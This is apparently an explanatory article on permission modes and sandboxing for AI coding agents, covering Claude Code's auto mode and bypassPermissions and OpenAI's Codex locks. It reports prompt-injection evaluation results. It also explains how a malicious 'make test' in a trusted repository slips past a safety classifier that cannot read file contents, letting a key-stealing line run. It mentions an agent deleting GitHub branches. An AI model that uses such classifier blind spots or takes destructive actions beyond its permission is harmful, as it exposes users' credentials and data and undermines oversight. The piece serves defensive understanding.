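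In an outside evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Against OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, which OpenAI has since updated. Against the three Claude models tested, no attacks succeeded in auto mode, and an average of 0.09% succeeded in `bypassPermissions`.

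Unlike those attacks, the malicious `make test` doesn't need to persuade a model to do something harmful. As Anthropic's engineers first described the classifier, it receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the contents of files the agent has read. This keeps hostile text in those files from influencing the classifier, but it also keeps the classifier from detecting the line that steals the keys. A default rule blocks running code cloned from external repositories, but the classifier also treats the repository the user is working in as trusted, and this user asked for the tests. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about repositories, which may help.

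A sandbox could stop the theft without analyzing the code, so Anthropic's documentation recommends isolation for unattended work even in auto mode. But a sandbox might not stop an agent from deleting GitHub branches, one of the mistakes in Anthropic's internal incident log, if the user lets the agent connect to GitHub.

Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026, so fewer sessions may now start in `bypassPermissions` than in June. Users who had set another default keep it unless they accept a prompt to switch, which they may see once.

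### Locks on full access

An organization can also forbid full access. OpenAI (2026) describes how it does this for its own staff. A managed file limits Codex to the `read-only` and `workspace-write` sandbox modes, and employees can't override it. OpenAI combines this limit with Auto-review and a list of approved network destinations, so staff have less reason to want full access.

Claude Code can enforce only its built-in sandbox in this way. It can't require sessions with `--dangerously-skip-permissions` to run inside a container or virtual machine. Anthropic says a company that wants to require this has to use device-management tools to stop people from installing Claude Code anywhere else.

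A lock also prevents developers from using the override when the sandbox fails. Unless the employer fixes the machine quickly, developers may move their work to a personal laptop or another agent that the company doesn't manage.
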